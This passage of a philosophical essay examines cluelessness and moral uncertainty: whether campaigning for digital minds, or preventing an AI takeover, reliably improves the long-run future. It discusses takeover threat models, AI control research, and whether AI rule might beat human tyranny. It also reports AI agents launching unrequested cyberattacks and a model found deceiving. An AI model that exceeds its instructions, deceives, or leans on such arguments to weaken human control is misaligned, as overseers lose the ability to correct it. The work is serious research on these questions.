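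Sorting possible futures into finer categories helps less than a campaigner might hope. The categories could be based on how hard it is to identify sentience, how much sympathy the public already feels for AIs and how cooperative AIs are by default. But ten such features with three levels each produce 59,049 combinations, and each combination still covers very different futures.

As with the pause, the campaigner may therefore be left with a range of expected values from negative to positive. A small extra benefit would then not settle whether to campaign.

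### Conclusions that keep reversing

A crucial consideration is an argument that would overturn a conclusion about where to direct effort, instead of merely adjusting it. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, gives the example of a hiker with a map and compass who is working out how much water to pour away to lighten the load. The hiker then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose. The calculations about water were fine, but the hiker may have been walking in the wrong direction all along.

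Bostrom's examples are alarming because the conclusion reverses more than once. The table shows his reasoning about whether to fund nanotechnology, the building of materials and machines at the scale of molecules.

| Consideration | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| It could transform medicine, manufacturing and clean energy | Fund it |
| Armies or terrorists could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction | Don't fund it |
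| Somebody will develop it anyway, and irresponsible people would make it more dangerous | Fund it |
| The responsible people are already ahead, so more money only leaves less time to prepare | Don't add funding |
| Nobody prepares seriously until a big project begins, and a project that begins earlier takes longer, which leaves more time to prepare | Start a big project at once |
| Superintelligence could remove the dangers of nanotechnology, but not the other way round, so it should come first | Oppose funding |
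| Opposition would alienate the scientists who could make the technology safer | Don't oppose it |

He calls such a sequence a deliberation ladder, and sees no clear reason to think this one is complete. He builds another about whether to vote, in which the conclusion changes direction about ten times before he stops. The argument about campaigning for digital minds already has several steps. AIs may suffer, so we should campaign, but sympathy for them could help a misaligned AI take over, so we shouldn't. Then again, misaligned AIs may cooperate with people who treat them well, so perhaps we should campaign after all, unless, as DiGiovanni adds, the most powerful ones wouldn't cooperate with humans anyway.

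Bostrom included the welfare of digital minds among the areas where crucial considerations might remain undiscovered. He suggested that some of the processes running inside an AI might matter morally, and that there could be so many of them that their welfare outweighed everything else.

He thinks such reversals are especially likely for utilitarians, who aim for the greatest total welfare. Billions of people have tried to live ordinary good lives and found out what works, but nobody has had any feedback on how to benefit civilisations millions of years from now. The utilitarian goal is also hard to define if the universe is infinite. Humanity may be approaching a turning point, such as superintelligence, that people are only now beginning to understand. Some of the tools for thinking about these questions are also new, so people are still making basic discoveries with them.

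Greaves and MacAskill give the example of a medieval Christian who wanted to benefit the distant future. Such a person might have tried to spread the faith, perhaps by force, and would probably never have thought of promoting science.

These examples make it very likely that important considerations are still missing, but they are weaker evidence that a careful estimate would keep changing sign. In the nanotechnology ladder, each new consideration is treated as decisive, but someone adding up probabilities and stakes might find that the early ones matter much more than the later ones. Bostrom advises people to change their estimates by less than a striking new argument seems to warrant, because more such arguments will probably follow.

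### Counting the unknown as zero

MacAskill's assumption about who is born in later centuries is a mild form of the symmetry argument. He says the chance of doing harm through such effects cancels out the chance of doing even more good than expected, so people can focus on the effects they can estimate.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, applies similar reasoning to "black swans", important events that nobody foresees. He imagines assigning a 50% probability to a cure for Alzheimer's disease within seventy years. He would raise the figure if he expected most black swans to make a cure easier, and lower it if he expected most to make it harder. If he has no idea what they will be and no reason to think either kind is more likely, he leaves it at 50%, but expects to revise it a lot as surprises arrive.

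For the campaign, this means that the catch-all adds nothing to the difference in expected effects between campaigning and not campaigning. Greaves's argument about the pedestrian also concerns expected effects. In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, though, Lewis (2023) agrees with Greaves that the actual effects are extremely unlikely to cancel neatly.

Soares's argument is sound if people have no reason to think that the unknown factors lean one way. DiGiovanni denies that people are in this position. In a 2026 reply to his critics, he emphasised that his argument concerns possibilities about which people have ambiguous information, not those about which they have none.

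### What a new objection suggests about the rest

His reply to the symmetry argument has five steps:

1. Suppose that the catch-all contributes equally to the value of campaigning and of not campaigning.
2. Somebody then thinks of a new objection, such as the danger that sympathy helps a misaligned AI take over. That possibility moves from the catch-all to the list of known ones.
3. The discovery is also evidence about what is still in the catch-all. It gives some reasons to be more pessimistic about the rest and perhaps some reasons to be more optimistic.
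4. These reasons are presumably not exactly equal in strength, so the catch-all no longer contributes equally to both options.
5. To calculate the new contribution, one would need to know how likely people were to think of this objection given each possible content of the catch-all. Nothing fixes those probabilities.

A simple model shows how much depends on the fifth step. It has 100 undiscovered considerations, each worth one unit for or against the campaign, and their initial expected total is zero. Somebody then discovers one that counts against the campaign.

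If we knew that there were exactly 50 on each side, the remaining 99 would favour campaigning by one, and the total would still be zero. If each consideration were like a separate coin toss, we would learn nothing about the others from finding one objection, and the expected total would be −1. But if we regarded every split from 0–100 to 100–0 as equally likely, finding an objection would suggest that objections are common. We should then expect two thirds of the others to count against the campaign too, which brings the expected total to −34.

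In the last case, the objection itself contributes only one unit, and the other 33 come from what it suggests about undiscovered considerations. All three assumptions gave a total of zero before the discovery, so the original symmetry does not determine which one to use afterwards.

The model also assumes that people are equally likely to find any of the considerations, which is surely false. DiGiovanni lists several biases. People who like to act may think more readily of reasons why acting would help, and people who dislike risk, of what could go wrong. What occurs to someone also depends on their interests, their reading and whom they happen to talk to. In a small intellectual community, the founders' preoccupations can shape for years what everyone else considers. There is also much of the universe that we can't observe.

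This could affect the debate about digital minds. Researchers who spend their days imagining AI takeovers will naturally notice that sympathy for digital minds could contribute to one. Because we would expect them to find this objection, their finding it is weaker evidence that objections are common. The last two rows of the table add a bias of this kind to the model.

| Assumption about the 100 considerations | Share of the other 99 that count against campaigning | Expected total |
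|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50 on each side | 49.5% | 0 |
| Each one like a separate coin toss | 50% | −1 |
| Every split equally likely | 67% | −34 |
| Every split equally likely, and objections three times as easy to find | 61% | −22 |
| Every split equally likely, and favourable points three times as easy to find | 73% | −46 |

If we knew which way our biases leaned, we could correct for them. A campaigner who doesn't know might assume they are equally likely to lean either way, but DiGiovanni objects that this is the same symmetry argument, applied to our biases instead of the catch-all.

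### Whether future changes of mind average out

A natural answer is that, before the discovery, an objection and a favourable point were equally likely to turn up. If every split is equally likely, an objection takes the total to −34, and a favourable point would have taken it to +34. These average zero, so it was right to start at zero even though the next discovery was bound to move the total away from it.

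This is correct and follows from a general rule. Anyone with a single set of probabilities must expect their future changes of mind to average zero, because if they could predict the direction of a change, they should have made it already. So DiGiovanni can't show that the symmetry was a mistake beforehand just by saying that a discovery would break it.

But the rule doesn't require anyone's estimate to be zero. Someone whose total is −34 should also expect future changes to average zero, and should therefore stay at −34. Everyone deciding about digital minds has already heard the hopes and the objection, so none of them is still at the starting point.

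Averaging over the different assumptions would not return them to zero. Giving the five rows of the table equal weight produces a total of about −21, so the considerations don't cancel. An orthodox Bayesian would want a definite answer like this, but it depends on choosing those five rows and weighting them equally, which DiGiovanni would call arbitrary.

The table covers the discovery of a single objection, but a real campaigner has heard arguments on both sides. Someone who counts two hopes and one objection, and regards every split between the two sides as equally likely, should expect 60% of the undiscovered considerations to favour the campaign. But the count depends on how one divides up the arguments, a problem that also arose with the colours in the bookshelf example. Combining the two hopes into one would restore an exact balance, and then splitting the objection into "harder to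 monitor AIs" and "harder to shut them down" would tip it the other way.

DiGiovanni concludes that the campaigner should suspend judgment about the catch-all. He says that treating the reasons on both sides as balanced, when they don't seem balanced, introduces precision for no particular reason. An orthodox Bayesian can reject that conclusion and settle on a best guess, but will need an argument for the guess, which will rarely be exactly zero. The symmetry argument works for someone who has learned nothing that bears on the unknown considerations, but not for someone who has learned something and can't tell what to make of it.

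### The three premises

The problem with the catch-all is part of a larger argument about what DiGiovanni calls impartial altruism, which gives weight to every being that can be harmed or benefited, however distant. He made the argument in a series of posts in 2025 and restated it in 2026 with three premises. The argument compares any two actions, A and B.

1. **The normative premise.** To prefer A to B on impartial grounds, we must in some sense expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value. A feeling that A is the better sort of action is not enough.
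2. **The conceptual premise.** If our understanding of the consequences is vague enough, we have no grounds for expecting that A's value would come out higher than B's, lower, or the same.
3. **The empirical premise.** Our understanding of the consequences of any two actions is in fact that vague.

It follows that nobody has an impartial reason, on balance, to prefer any action to any other. Critics who use the symmetry argument dispute the third premise, because if the unknown consequences cancelled out, our ignorance of them would not matter. Other critics dispute the second premise, arguing that people should always settle on a best guess.

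DiGiovanni has tried to correct several misreadings. The first premise does not require us to know what the idealised version would conclude. For example, someone with exactly as much reason to expect a value of *x* as of −*x*, for every *x*, should expect zero. He also accepts that there are impartial reasons to give to a good charity, but there are also reasons against, and he thinks nobody can say which side is stronger.

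A commenter asked DiGiovanni whether the conclusion meant that nobody could say, on impartial grounds, whether giving $100 to a shrimp welfare charity is better than torturing one's family and friends. DiGiovanni said yes, but added that conscience and other moral views still forbid the torture. The commenter then asked how torturing someone for a minute compares with listening to music for a minute. DiGiovanni replied that he would be very confident the music was better if he ignored everything that happened after that minute.

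Many people will take this as proof that one of the premises is false. DiGiovanni cites Chappell and Mogensen for this kind of objection, which holds that some acts are so obviously better than others that we should reject any philosophical argument to the contrary. He answers that nobody can simply see which act has the better total consequences. We judge that by weighing up the consequences, and if our beliefs about them can't support a verdict, strong feelings don't help. This is a fair point about feelings, but the objection still has some force. Most people are more certain that torture makes the world worse than of any of the three premises, and it is reasonable to give up the premise one trusts least.

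### The sandwich objection

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has objected that the argument proves too much. People are unaware of some possible consequences of everything they do, and no ordinary person can build an exact model of even a simple decision. Presumably we are not clueless about everyday decisions, so why should we be clueless about the impartial good?

DiGiovanni discusses eating a sandwich. The sandwich could be dangerous in some way nobody has thought of, yet people eat lunch without suspending judgment, and he gives two reasons why they are right to. First, we understand bread and digestion well, so it would be arbitrary to imagine a hidden process that makes this sandwich deadly. Second, we have a long record of success with everyday problems, in which surprises tend to be small variations on what we expected. Neither reason applies to developing superintelligence or settling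 space, and the record of attempts to benefit the distant future includes several embarrassing reversals.

The entrant in the 2026 competition who described Alice's two piles doubts we can know that our models leave out less about sandwiches than about the far future. Unawareness concerns what lies outside those models. The entrant writes that there might be an "enormous sandwich-related leviathan lurking out of sight". Nobody has eaten this particular sandwich before, so applying past experience to it also requires a leap. The entrant thinks judgments about the far future require the same kind of leap, only a longer one.

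DiGiovanni's argument is the stronger one here, mainly because of his second reason. A record of outcomes covers every cause, including those nobody has thought of. If ten million people eat a chain's sandwiches and none of them dies as a result, the chance that the next sandwich is deadly is very probably below about one in three million. Even an unforeseen danger, such as a leviathan that killed one customer in a thousand, would have killed about 10,000 people by then. The record therefore places a limit on the catch-all. We have no such record for actions that affect the next billion years, because nobody has seen how any of them turned out.

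The entrant is more persuasive about cases in between. Skilled forecasters beat chance on questions about wars and elections, even though each war or election is partly new and forecasters can't list everything that might matter. The entrant thinks predictions get steadily weaker from dice to geopolitics to the far future, but never become worthless.

DiGiovanni agrees that the difference is one of degree. He draws the line where a comparison starts to depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. The outcome of a war depends on human motives and social forces that forecasters know fairly well, while the long-run effects of an AI policy may depend on mechanisms unlike any they have seen. He also notes that expert forecasters who debated AI risk at length still gave probabilities that differed by several orders of magnitude. If their intuitions properly accounted for the unknown,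 he argues, they should have agreed more closely.

Another competition entry, a short story, shows how hard it is to tell where judgments become arbitrary. Passengers ride a train towards Arbitraryland, whose inhabitants hold views about the impartial good that are no better justified than the opposite views. The first stop has a button that is certain to make humanity vanish. Most passengers (at least those who think extinction would be bad) are confident that nobody should press it, and stay on board. Later stops involve preventing first a superintelligence, then a group of bioengineers, then the leaders of all the nuclear powers from trying to kill everyone.

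The less likely the attackers are to succeed, the more it matters that people who survive a failed attempt might become much more careful, which may prevent a larger disaster. One person with long experience of such speculative arguments always stops following them before they reach the first choice that anyone really faces, which is whether to lobby the American government to take nuclear risks more seriously. She can't say exactly where she draws the line.

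The button is a counterexample to the third premise if "any two actions" includes imaginary ones. DiGiovanni presumably meant only the choices that people actually face, and the story's author reads him that way. But once we allow that some comparisons are justified, the third premise needs support case by case. The border between justified and unjustified comparisons is vague, so it is hard to be sure that every real choice falls on the unjustified side.

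The campaign for digital minds probably lies beyond it if the aim is to improve the whole future. But the campaign's effects over the next few years depend on how people respond to machines that appear to suffer, which researchers could test. They could show volunteers an AI that seems distressed and see whether the volunteers are slower to shut it down when it misbehaves. Like the sandwich record, such an experiment would capture the effects of causes that nobody had thought to list. It would also give campaigners a rough idea of how seriously to take the main objection, at least for today's AIs and today's public.

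## Whether preventing an AI takeover makes the future better

Most work on AI risk aims to stop AI systems from permanently taking control from humanity. The earlier cases were mostly about whether some action would serve that aim. But people also disagree about the aim, and about whether the whole future would go better if humans stayed in control.

A takeover could kill all eight billion people alive today, so anyone who counts only their interests has a strong reason to prevent it. The case for preventing it is less secure for people who also count everyone who might live later. They usually think that extinction would be worse than the deaths it involves. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly, and that the key difference seems to be that others will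 outlive them. One common explanation of why this matters is that the future could contain an enormous number of flourishing lives. But if so, the value of survival depends on who would live in the future, and how well, with and without a takeover.

### Vast suffering

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks* (MichaelStJules, 2021) pointed out that some AI takeovers would involve very little suffering. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might fill the galaxy with machinery that feels nothing. It could still cause suffering incidentally, for instance by running simulations or coming into conflict with other agents. But people who keep control are more likely to create huge numbers of conscious beings, some of whom might suffer terribly. Safety research may therefore make some kinds of extreme suffering more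 likely by preventing extinction.

The commenter steve2152, who does safety research and declared a conflict of interest, replied by comparing the possible outcomes to places a dart might land. The bullseye, an AI that does what people want, has a high positive score. Other parts of the board have very negative scores, because an AI with a distorted version of human goals might create minds that suffer. A single error could turn "minimise suffering" into "maximise suffering". Missing the board scores zero, because an AI with a random goal would almost certainly create neither pleasure nor pain.

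Getting better at giving AIs the goals we intend is dangerous if it only replaces random goals with ones that are near the intended goals but harmful. But steve2152 thinks developers will get near the intended goals anyway, because everyone who builds an AI wants it to do roughly what they ask. Better methods would then bring the AI's goals closer to what developers intend. He admitted that this applied mainly to the kind of AI he works on, and that other designs might end up with random goals.

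MichaelStJules doubted that aligning an AI more closely with our values reduces extreme suffering, even if developers always achieve at least partial alignment. If an AI that shares more of our values is more interested in creating sentient beings, each improvement in alignment could also increase the number of beings who might suffer.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give a broader reply in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They accept that preventing extinction would be bad if the future were bad on balance. But in the takeovers they have in mind, the AI goes on to settle the stars with a vast workforce, most of it digital and possibly conscious. A huge civilisation then exists with or without a takeover, so safety work can improve the future even if that civilisation is worse than none. This answers people who think the future will be bad whoever controls it, but not MichaelStJules, whose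 objection concerns takeovers that leave hardly anyone to suffer.

Whether preventing an AI takeover makes the future better depends heavily on how much weight suffering gets. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) mentions a draft estimate that bads like suffering deserve about four to ten times the weight of goods like happiness. At a weight of ten, a future is good on balance if it has 20 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, but bad if it has only five. MacAskill expects suffering to be less common than missed opportunities for happiness, though he is far from certain that this makes s-risks a lower priority.

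### Malevolent human rule

Preventing an AI takeover does not guarantee that decent people will be in charge. Greaves and MacAskill describe an authoritarian leader who rules the world with an AI police force and army, then hands power to an AI with the same ideology. Such a regime could last as long as civilisation does. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking that an AI that seized power would be less bad than a human who did.

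Davidson first compares the average human with the average AI. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers reward AIs for being honest and kind and can monitor them much more closely. But an agent that seizes power is unlikely to be average. The developers of an AI that seizes power have evidently failed to make it accept human control, though they may have partly succeeded in giving it good values. A human who seizes power is more likely than most to be callous and self-obsessed, and may also be sadistic or vengeful. Davidson also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer catastrophic blunders than a human ruler, though the human could avoid them by taking an AI's advice.

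He also gives reasons for doubt. AIs' values may vary more than people's do, so the ones that seize power could be further from the average. A ruler whose power is completely secure has less reason to mistreat anyone. Future AIs may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward productivity rather than kindness, and might then use most of the future for things of no value to anyone. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay recalled that several people on the site had already concluded that a human takeover was probably better in expectation.

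Davidson first published the essay in January 2025, when he described current AIs as "really nice and ethical". That description is harder to defend after the unrequested cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents and the deception that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra. Still, an agent that exceeds its instructions has mainly failed to accept limits, which is the failure Davidson thinks a takeover would reveal. Exceeding instructions is much weaker evidence that an AI would be cruel once in power.

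Even if he is right, preventing an AI takeover could still be good, because it will not always lead to tyranny. Suppose an AI takeover is worth 0, decent human government 1 and a malevolent ruler −1. Prevention then improves the future on average if malevolent rulers follow in fewer than half of cases. If a malevolent ruler is worth −9, one case in ten is enough to cancel the benefit. So this consideration matters most to people who think tyranny could be far worse than an AI takeover, and it gives them a reason to work against both.

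### Aliens who would use the same space

The usual argument for survival assumes that space stays empty if humanity never settles it. Maxime Riché's *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI* considers the possibility that aliens would eventually settle it instead. He assumes that other civilisations would get 84% of the resources humanity would have used, and would create 90% as much value with them. About 75% of the value would then exist without us, so preventing extinction by a pandemic or a nuclear war would matter only about a quarter as much in the long term.

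But the possibility of aliens strengthens the case for preventing takeover by a misaligned AI that would settle space, because that AI would take resources that aliens might have used well. Riché's model shows how the same possibility may instead reverse the case for some other safety work.

Riché's model gives a well-aligned civilisation from Earth a value of 1 and a misaligned one a value of 0. In his more optimistic scenario, two thirds of the civilisations Earth might send into space are aligned, so their average value is 0.67. Aliens would produce 75% of that, or 0.5. If a catastrophe would have left space to the aliens, saving humanity from it is therefore worthwhile only if humanity has at least an even chance of getting alignment right afterwards. A programme that mostly saves humanity when it is handling alignment badly could do harm. Riché suggests AI control as a possible example,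 but calls the idea speculative.

Both percentages are open to doubt. The 84% depends on a form of evidential decision theory under which people should treat their choices as evidence about the choices of exact copies of themselves elsewhere in the universe. The 90% is a guess based largely on our ignorance of how human and alien civilisations would differ, and that ignorance doesn't show that their values would be nearly equal.

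The best reply to the argument as a whole is that people can influence what humanity does but not what aliens do. If we can steer our civilisation towards an unusually good future, we should prefer that future to one shaped by an average alien civilisation. This reply requires some confidence that we know which changes would make the future better.

### AI successors whose lives have value

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* summarises the standard argument that a takeover would waste the future. According to this argument, human values are fragile, so even an AI with similar goals would probably create a future with almost no value, which would be about as bad as an empty universe.

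However, the AIs themselves might have good lives. Greaves and MacAskill think digital beings could plausibly have moral status comparable to ours, and much of the case for a vast future population depends on this. Someone who counts happy digital minds when estimating how much humanity could achieve should also count them after a takeover. MacAskill also allows that a society run by AIs could reach a near-best future if the AIs found the right moral view and acted on it.

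This makes it unsafe to assume that every takeover would lead to a worthless future, but it does not make takeovers as good as human control on average. AIs that can be happy can also be miserable, and an AI that seizes power may not care which they are. Humans who keep control could share power with AIs later, once they know more about which AIs are conscious and what they want. A takeover would probably remove that option permanently. This is a strong reason to prefer human control for now, provided that the people in control would stay open to sharing power.

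### Survival and the quality of the future

Some recent work accepts that survival is good but gives higher priority to improving the future that follows. MacAskill separates the chance of avoiding a near-worthless future from the value of the future if we do avoid one. He illustrates this with an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10% of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve.

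If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and surviving futures are worth 10% of the best feasible future, then guaranteeing survival would gain 2% of the best feasible future (20 percentage points of survival times 10%). Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 90 percentage points of value in the 80% of cases where humanity survives, a gain of 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as removing all risk to survival. If the chance of survival is instead 95% and surviving futures are worth 5%, the ratio rises from 36 to 361.

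These calculations compare how much each problem matters but leave out how easily it can be solved. MacAskill thinks the best argument against his position is that the future is difficult to improve, and he claims only that the two kinds of work are about equally important. Work on survival also has broad support. Tremlett (2025), in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, suggested asking whether any way of raising the future's value is as widely supported as reducing extinction risk.

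None of this makes survival harmful, since the gain from it is smaller but still positive. MacAskill comes closer to that conclusion when he considers which worlds safety work would save. A world that only just avoids catastrophe is more likely than others to be badly coordinated or badly led, so its future is probably worse. If such futures are worth 5% rather than 10%, guaranteeing survival adds 1% instead of 2%. It would be harmful only if these futures were worse than nothing on average.

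MacAskill's illustration treats a misaligned takeover as worth roughly zero. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against assuming that every future is either close to the best possible or close to worthless, partly because different groups may end up sharing the available resources. An AI that took over might still leave humans a small part of the universe, and humans who kept control might waste most of its resources. Futures with and without a takeover both vary widely in value, so comparing them means comparing two averages that nobody knows well.

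The swapping test shows that these considerations don't simply cancel. Swapping the rulers in "a human ruler might be crueller than an AI" gives "an AI might be crueller than a human ruler", which is also believable, but for different reasons. The first claim depends on what kind of person seizes power and the second on what developers reward in training, so their probabilities need not be equal.

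### Two kinds of robustness

DiGiovanni distinguishes between two conditions that safety work has to meet, a distinction he credits to Anni Leskelä. One is outcome robustness, which means that moving the target in the intended direction would make the world better overall. Here the target is the chance of an AI takeover, and the considerations about suffering, tyranny, aliens and AI successors all bear on this condition.

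Implementation robustness means the action moves the target in the intended direction and has no side effects bad enough to outweigh the benefit. Research on AI control might fail the first condition if it made companies so complacent about misaligned models that a takeover became more likely. It might fail the second if it prevented a takeover but intensified a race that ended in a war with new weapons of mass destruction.

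DiGiovanni warns that people easily overlook that evidence for one condition is not evidence for the other. Even if a survey proved that takeovers would be terrible, we would still need evidence that a particular research programme prevents them. Similarly, a successful test of a control method would not show whether humans would run the universe better than the AI.

### The lock-in model

DiGiovanni models a programme of work on AI control to show how both conditions can fail. He assumes that the long-run future depends mainly on whose values become locked in, meaning that they govern civilisation more or less permanently. In his model, these could be the values of rogue AIs, relatively benevolent humans or relatively malevolent humans. A fourth category covers all other outcomes, including disasters that prevent anyone on Earth from settling space.

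The programme's effect is the sum of the changes it makes to the probability of each future, each multiplied by the value of that future. The table gives his ranges, then one set of figures under which the programme is good and another under which it is bad. A change of −0.02 is a fall of two percentage points.

| Locked-in future | Range for the change in probability | Change in both cases | Range for value | Value, favourable case | Value, unfavourable case |
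|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AIs | −0.02 to 0.01 | −0.020 | 0 to 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans | −0.005 to 0.01 | +0.010 | 0.2 to 2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans | Whatever makes the changes add up to zero | +0.001 | −0.5 to 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Everything else | −0.021 to 0.026 | +0.009 | −0.2 to 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the favourable case, the net effect is

(−0.020 × 0.7) + (0.010 × 2.0) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = +0.0058.

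In the unfavourable case, the second term falls from 0.020 to 0.002 and the total is −0.0122. Both programmes reduce the chance of a rogue AI future by two percentage points. The only difference is the value of a future under benevolent humans, so this is a failure of outcome robustness.

With the other figures fixed, the programme breaks even when the benevolent human future is worth 1.42, about twice as much as the rogue one. The threshold is that high because only half the probability taken from rogue AIs goes to benevolent humans, and nearly all of the rest goes to "everything else", which is worth nothing here. If all that probability went to benevolent humans, their future would only need to be worth more than 0.7.

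Two other pairs of cases illustrate failures of implementation. In one pair, the programme lowers the chance of a rogue future by half a percentage point in the first case and raises it by the same amount in the second. Its net effect is +0.0005 in the first case and −0.0045 in the second. A rogue future is worth exactly zero in both cases. The second case is worse because the rogue AIs displace "everything else", which is worth 0.5 and whose probability falls by two percentage points instead of one.

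In the last pair, the programme always lowers the chance of a rogue future by 0.2 points. If all of that goes to benevolent humans, the effect is +0.0010. If only a fifth does and the rest goes to "everything else", now worth −0.2, the effect is −0.0003. We can write the condition for success in this pair as a formula. If a share *s* of the prevented takeovers leads to benevolent human futures worth *b*, the remainder leads to futures worth *w*, and a rogue future is worth *r*, prevention is good when

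*s* × *b* + (1 − *s*) × *w* > *r*.

Here *b* is 0.6, *w* is −0.2 and *r* is 0.1, so the share has to be above 37.5%.

### What invented numbers can show

DiGiovanni says he pulled the exact numbers "out of thin air", and that this is his point. He thinks nobody has good reason to give narrower ranges. Since the programme's effect is positive under some of these estimates and negative under others, he concludes that we should not call it better or worse than doing nothing.

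Anyone who accepts ranges like the model's, and who requires an option to be better on every estimate, can't conclude that the programme is good. This isn't evidence that AI control is harmful, because the possibility of harm in the results comes from the model's assumed ranges. Arithmetic can't settle whether to accept those ranges.

Averaging doesn't give a clear verdict, because the sign of the result depends on what one averages. Taking the middle of every range gives a net effect of about +0.0019, while averaging DiGiovanni's six cases gives about −0.0016. He chose the cases to illustrate reversals, so they are not a fair sample, but there is little reason to trust the middle of an invented range either. Most of the positive figure also comes from "everything else", the future that people understand least. This supports his claim that a precise estimate can hide an arbitrary choice.

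The ranges can also be criticised because DiGiovanni, to keep the model simple, lets the value of each future vary independently of the others. The unfavourable case therefore combines a rogue future worth 0.7 with a benevolent human future worth 0.2. Some facts, such as how much happiness digital minds can have, would probably push both values in the same direction. Someone might reasonably reject a combination in which the rogue future is worth three and a half times as much as the benevolent human one.

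Rejecting it is not enough to justify the programme, however. If both futures are worth 0.7, the net effect is still −0.0072, because so many of the prevented takeovers lead to worthless futures. A defender would also have to argue that prevention usually leads to benevolent human control. This is more useful to debate than whether the future is knowable at all, because people can study what would probably follow if a given safety method worked.

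### Greaves and MacAskill on imprecision

Greaves and MacAskill think that no plausible amount of imprecision would undermine the case for work on AI risk. They use estimates they consider very cautious, namely that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe this century and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. That spending would lower the total risk by at least 0.001 percentage points. If the future would otherwise contain 10^24 people, every $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives. If it would contain only 10^14, the figure is 100 lives, compared with 0.025 for $100 spent on bednets.

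The work looks like a poor use of money only if we assume the smaller population, a 0.001% chance of catastrophe, and spending that prevents only 0.001% of catastrophes, which together give 0.001 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill think this combination is unreasonable as a precise estimate. They also doubt that any reasonable set of probability assignments would include it, though they admit that this second claim is less clear.

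Their argument works well against the objection that AI risk work achieves too little. But they multiply only positive numbers, so the result can be a tiny benefit and never a harm. DiGiovanni objects that the calculation understates how easily an intervention could backfire. A large future population also increases the harm from backfiring, not just the benefit from success.

Suppose the spending has a probability *h* of working as they hope, and otherwise does equal harm. With 10^24 future people, every $100 is worth (2*h* − 1) trillion lives, which is a gain of 20 billion lives if *h* is 51% and a loss of 20 billion if *h* is 49%. So if the set of reasonable probabilities for *h* extends even slightly below 50%, the work is much worse than useless on at least one of them. In this simple model, their claim about imprecision means that *h* is above 50% on every reasonable assignment.

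They do give a reason to think so. Safety research might make AI safer, as intended, and they say it would be "overly pessimistic" to insist that success is no more likely than the opposite. This is persuasive if success means fewer takeovers. But DiGiovanni is judging the effect on the whole future, and he only declines to rule out that harm is at least as likely as benefit. An answer to him would have to show that his pessimistic estimates are unreasonable, not merely that nobody has to accept them.

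### Trying and not trying

In the exchange about extreme suffering, steve2152 made a simpler case for optimism. He imagined two equally skilled teams that get the rulebook of a complicated new board game an hour before they play. One team studies it and plans for different situations, while the other throws it away and watches television. The first team has had no feedback, and some of its ideas may be counterproductive, but he would still bet on that team. Likewise, he thinks doing a good deal of safety research is easily better in expectation than not thinking about the problem in advance.

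The analogy supports the first part of implementation robustness, that people who try to prevent takeovers will probably make them less likely. It offers less support for the second part, because nothing that happens outside the game matters to the result. It has no bearing on outcome robustness, because both teams already know what counts as winning, whereas people who try to improve the whole future may be wrong about which outcome to aim for, even if they are good at achieving it.

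Critics have similarly argued against DiGiovanni that our intuitions about what does good need only be slightly better than chance to guide a choice. He replies that the biases affecting which ideas occur to us may also distort these intuitions, and he sees no clear way to weigh that possibility against forecasters' short-term successes.

MichaelStJules agreed that unpublished research seemed mostly harmless apart from the time it takes, but denied that it must therefore be good in expectation. He quoted Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who had found that nearly every AI-related intervention he investigated was almost as likely to be harmful as beneficial. Muehlhauser mostly ended up funding research and training instead. steve2152 said he would expect more projects to have serious downsides in governance, where Muehlhauser mainly worked, than in technical research.

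The two also disagreed about how much doubt should stop a project. steve2152 argued that a firefighter doesn't hesitate to spray a burning wall just because anything might happen when it gets wet. He would abandon a project with a clear and specific benefit only if it posed a comparably clear and specific danger. MichaelStJules replied that the dangers he had in mind were comparably clear and specific. His own test was whether a reasonable person could disagree about the trade-off, and he assumed that a reasonable person could until someone had worked through it in detail.

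steve2152 and MichaelStJules eventually agreed that some safety research helps on some plausible views and does no harm on any, while other research helps on some views and does harm on others. steve2152 put most technical work in the first group, while MichaelStJules put almost none there. Research on preventing accidental sign errors in an AI's goals seems to fit the first group, because hardly anyone wants an AI to maximise suffering by mistake. Research on giving an AI the full range of human values is more likely to belong to the second, since it might bring the AI closer to the intended goals but also teach it what people would most hate.

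## How to choose when considerations do not cancel

The funder who was considering the benchmark now has $300,000 and a second application, for bednets. At about $3,000 a life, the money would buy enough bednets to save 100 children. It could instead pay for the benchmark, which might help governments prevent an AI catastrophe or help companies cause one. Suppose the benchmark would raise or lower the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, that is 800 lives in expectation. If *h* is the probability that the benchmark lowers the risk, funding it would save (2*h* − 1) × 800 lives in expectation, which is more than the bednets would save if *h* is above 56.25%.

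The funder has specific reasons on both sides and can't narrow *h* to less than a range of 0.45 to 0.65. Across that range, the benchmark's expected value runs from 80 lives lost to 240 lives saved. (All these figures are invented, apart from the price of the nets.)

### When the rule permits nearly everything

Under maximality the funder may choose either option, because each is better on some of the probabilities in the range. Mogensen argues that the nets don't beat even a frivolous use of the money, such as granting wishes through the Make-A-Wish Foundation, so the choice of benchmark doesn't explain the result. In 2013 the foundation let Miles Scott, a boy who had finished treatment for leukaemia, spend a day as Batman's sidekick while thousands of people lined the streets of San Francisco. At an average of $7,500 a wish, the funder's money would pay for 40 wishes.

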